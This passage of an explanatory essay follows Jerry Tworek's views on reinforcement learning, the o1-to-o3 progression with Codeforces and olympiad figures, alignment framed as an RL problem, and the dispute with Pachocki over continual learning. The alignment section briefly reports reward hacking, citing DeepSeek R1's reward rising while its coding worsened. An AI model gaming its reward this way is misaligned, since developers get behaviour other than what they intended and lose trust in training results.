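Tworek introduced RL with the example of training a dog, which gets a treat for behaving well and a sign of displeasure for behaving badly. He defined the "policy" as the model's behaviour, a function from what it observes to what it does, and the "environment" as everything the model interacts with. The environment changes in response to the model's actions, just as a guitar makes a different sound depending on which string the player plucks.

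On this account, RL can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces occasionally. A model with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would write any particular three-token answer about once in $100{,}000^3 = 10^{15}$ attempts, so a verifier would almost never have anything to reward. DeepSeek's pre-trained model, by contrast, already solved 15.6% of its AIME problems before RL began.

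Tworek also thought that pre-trained models needed reinforcement learning. According to Kowalski, he recalled that people at OpenAI were disappointed with GPT-4 when its pre-training ended, because its longer answers weren't coherent, and that RLHF fixed this. The story is compatible with OpenAI's finding that RLHF left GPT-4's average exam score about the same, since a multiple-choice exam doesn't test whether a long answer is coherent. Kowalski also says that adding RLHF to GPT-4 produced the "ChatGPT moment", but that can't be quite right, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 on an earlier model, four months before GPT-4.

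Tworek said RL is also harder to scale than pre-training because more can go wrong. He likened pre-training to making steel and RL to making semiconductors. The comparison makes sense because pre-training uses a fixed body of text and one simple objective, whereas an RL run has to keep generating new attempts, grade them correctly and find problems of the right difficulty for a model that keeps changing. Tworek said DeepSeek's publication of GRPO helped American laboratories that lacked advanced RL programmes to train reasoning models sooner.

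Tworek thought RL could work beyond mathematics and code, anywhere that someone could evaluate the result and compute a feedback signal, even if answers weren't simply right or wrong. A few months later, he explained that this condition is often hard to meet.

### From o1 to o3 to "o3.1"

The MAD Podcast's show notes describe o1 as "a tech demo good at puzzles" and o3 as "the tool-use shift". These are the show's words, but Kowalski also reports that Tworek considered o1 mainly good at puzzles and more a technical demonstration than a useful product. Tworek said o3, which could use tools, draw on several sources and keep searching for an answer, was the first reasoning model he fully trusted.

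According to the show notes, Tworek called GPT-5 roughly "o3.1". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* sounds more ambitious, describing "significant advances" in reducing hallucinations and following instructions, as well as gains in writing, coding and health. Both descriptions can be true, because Tworek was talking about where the model came from and OpenAI was telling customers what they would notice.

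OpenAI's measurements support most of the account of the move from o1 to o3, with one correction. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, which Tworek co-wrote, compares o1 and an early o3 with o1-ioi, the version of o1 that OpenAI built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile | Olympiad score, 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
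| o1 | 1,673 | 89th | not reported |
| o1-ioi, without a selection strategy | 1,807 | 93rd | 156 (random choice) |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 | 96th | not reported |
| o1-ioi, full selection strategy | 2,214 | 98th | 213 |
| o3 (early checkpoints) | 2,724 | 99.8th | 395.64 |

In the full selection strategy, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of an olympiad problem. It also wrote generators that produced 256 test inputs, and checkers that removed invalid ones. The engineers' procedure then grouped programs that gave identical outputs, scored the groups and chose which programs to submit. On Codeforces, o1-ioi finished 541 points above o1, and about three quarters of that gain came from choosing among programs rather than from the extra training.

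With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection strategy, o1-ioi scored 362.14 at the olympiad, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. So it could often write a good enough program but couldn't reliably identify it. o3 needed much less help. OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken o3 the most computation to generate.

The correction is that OpenAI had already trained o1 to write and run code, according to the paper, although it had not done this for o1-preview. At least in programming, o3 used the same tool better, for example by checking its fast programs against slow ones. "The tool-use shift" better describes what ChatGPT users saw, since o3 could also search the web.

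"Good at puzzles" also slightly understates what o1 could do. On HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 project-style programming tasks, o1-preview's first-attempt success rate was about 10 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's, and o1 added another 3. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in existing software, o1-preview scored 8.1 points higher than GPT-4o, o1 added another 8.6, and o3 another 22.8. The biggest step came with o3, as Tworek said, but the earlier models had made some progress on practical work. OpenAI trained o3 with much more compute than o1, and used more recent data for the checkpoint it tested on the olympiad, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RL or of tools.

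### Alignment as an RL problem

Turck also asked about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. According to Kowalski, Tworek said that alignment problems are essentially reinforcement learning problems, that a model has to understand its actions and their consequences to choose well, and that alignment work will never be finished because human values keep changing.

This is plausible, since if RL can teach a model to check its code, it can presumably also teach it to refuse a dangerous request or admit a mistake. But the reward only approximates what the developer wants, and a model may learn to earn the reward without doing what the developer wants. DeepSeek ran into this with R1, when the preference reward kept rising while the model's programming got worse.

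Treating alignment as an RL problem therefore doesn't solve the hardest part, which is finding a reward that captures what people want. Training harder against a poor reward can make alignment worse.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described a different difficulty in a spring 2026 interview, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, transcribed by The Transcript Desk. He said that many of the longer-term challenges of alignment are about generalization, particularly which values a model falls back on. A developer can reward good behaviour in every situation it thinks of and still not know what the model will do in situations it didn't anticipate. By then, Tworek had a similar worry about capabilities.

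### What changed in January 2026

Tworek recorded an interview with the Core Memory podcast days after announcing his departure, and it was released on 22 January. The Decoder reported that he had once thought scaling RL would lead directly to AGI, but RL had turned out less powerful than he expected. He now thought AGI would also require multimodal perception (handling inputs such as images and sound as well as text) and continual learning (lasting learning from new experience after deployment). He still expected AGI by 2029.

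A longer summary, Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek: Why One of OpenAI's Top Researchers Walked Away* (2026), dates the old belief to about a year and a half earlier, which would be shortly before o1 came out. It quotes him as having been certain that "scaling RL to the max equals AGI". The quotation may be unreliable, because the same summary says OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever proposed that "the age of research is ending", roughly the reverse of what he had been arguing. But The Decoder's article supports the substance of the quotation.

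The change looks less sudden given the October interview, in which Tworek had already rejected the idea that pure RL was the only path to AGI and said he expected future systems to add new components. But he also thought OpenAI was on the right track, and that progress would come from adding to existing architectures rather than replacing them. In January he said he found entirely new architectures more interesting than further improvements to the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all large language models. He may have had some of these doubts in October and felt freer to voice them after leaving OpenAI.

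In an August 2026 conversation with the AI researcher Rohan Anil, Tworek said that large-scale RL had not been the missing piece he had expected.

Anil also said that chains of thought make up for a model's limited depth. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, $L$, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before producing the next token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result back and continue. Over $T$ tokens, the longest possible sequence of steps grows from about $L$ to about $L \times T$. If Anil is right, o1's long chains helped partly by getting around a constraint of the architecture, and a different architecture might not need to write so much. Tworek had complained about the same constraint in January, according to Stellar Moments, and wanted systems that could spend more computation on harder problems.

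### The argument for continual learning

Tworek explained his reasons most fully on another podcast, Unsupervised Learning. Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026) summarizes the episode. He thought RL had "basically no limits" for improving a model at whatever a laboratory trained it to do. Asked how models perform outside their training, he said "probably not that great".

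High test scores don't settle the matter, because the tests tend to resemble the training tasks. The Codeforces contests OpenAI used, for example, took place after o3's training data cut-off, and OpenAI also searched for leaked problems, so o3 was almost certainly not reproducing memorised answers. But the problems had the same format and the same kind of grading as many it would have been trained on.

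When a model does badly at something, the lab can add data for that weakness and train the next version. Tworek called this loop "really powerful" but slow. It also depends on people noticing the weakness. The deployed model learns nothing lasting from its failure because its weights don't change.

Tworek said that when models fail, users "get kind of hopeless pretty quickly," according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*. Stellar Moments misreported this as the models becoming hopeless. A user can paste in the error message, rephrase the request or offer encouragement, but has no good way to make the model update its beliefs. Tworek said he would not call a system AGI unless it could work through difficulties and get itself unstuck.

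Simply leaving training switched on wouldn't solve this, in his view, because training is fragile. Engineers work hard to keep a run stable, and without that work the model can start to produce gibberish. People absorb new information all day and very rarely break down that way.

He also explained why RL might not fill the gap by itself. A maths problem gives feedback in seconds, but someone starting a company may wait five or ten years to find out whether an early decision was good or merely lucky. This limits his October claim that RL can work wherever there is a feedback signal, because for some of the most valuable work the signal comes too late or is too ambiguous to train on.

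Tworek acknowledged that reinforcement learning might still be at an early stage and might generalize more broadly with scale. He leaned towards thinking that something new was needed, and saw this partly as an economic question of whether another method could get more out of less data. Stellar Moments praised him for having "no product to sell and no position to defend", but he later founded Core Automation, so his statements since then come from someone with a company to promote.

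Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL, agrees with Tworek about the need for continual learning. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* presents the argument that the world is far more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. Sutton is more optimistic about the engineering and calls catastrophic forgetting, in which new training wipes out old abilities, "totally curable". He too has a company working on the problem.

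### Are the models already learning?

Pachocki, with whom Tworek had reportedly been at odds before leaving, gave the most direct answer. He agreed that continual learning was the goal but said he was "a little confused" by the movement around it. Models can already learn from their context, the text available to them as they work, without any change to their weights. To Pachocki, this ability was what made GPT-3 exciting, and the purpose of RL is to improve it. On that view, the o-series was already work on continual learning.

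He was also more hopeful about tasks with slow feedback. He said the first day of a year-long maths project is much like a task in law or medicine, because partial progress is hard to judge in both. He said OpenAI had seen encouraging signs when it scaled RL in these more general areas, but he gave no figures.

Much of this dispute is about what should count as learning. A model that reads an error message, works out what went wrong and fixes its program has learned something in an ordinary sense, but it will usually lose the lesson by the next conversation unless someone saves it and puts it back in the context. Pachocki's answer depends on context being large and well organized enough to serve as memory, while Tworek's depends on no amount of context being enough.

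The existing approach's progress supports Pachocki's view. He said that until recently OpenAI's models couldn't solve even simple maths problems, and that by the time of the interview they were moving into research-level mathematics. He also said that learning from context is even more data-efficient than RL, which is relevant to Tworek's wish for a method that learns more from less data. He expected the remaining work to take further ideas as well as more scale.

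Progress in mathematics doesn't settle the dispute, because a model can solve a very hard problem and retain nothing from it. A more direct test would be to give a model saved notes from its own failures and see whether it kept improving at related problems over several weeks, as a person would. If it did, Pachocki's answer would look much stronger.
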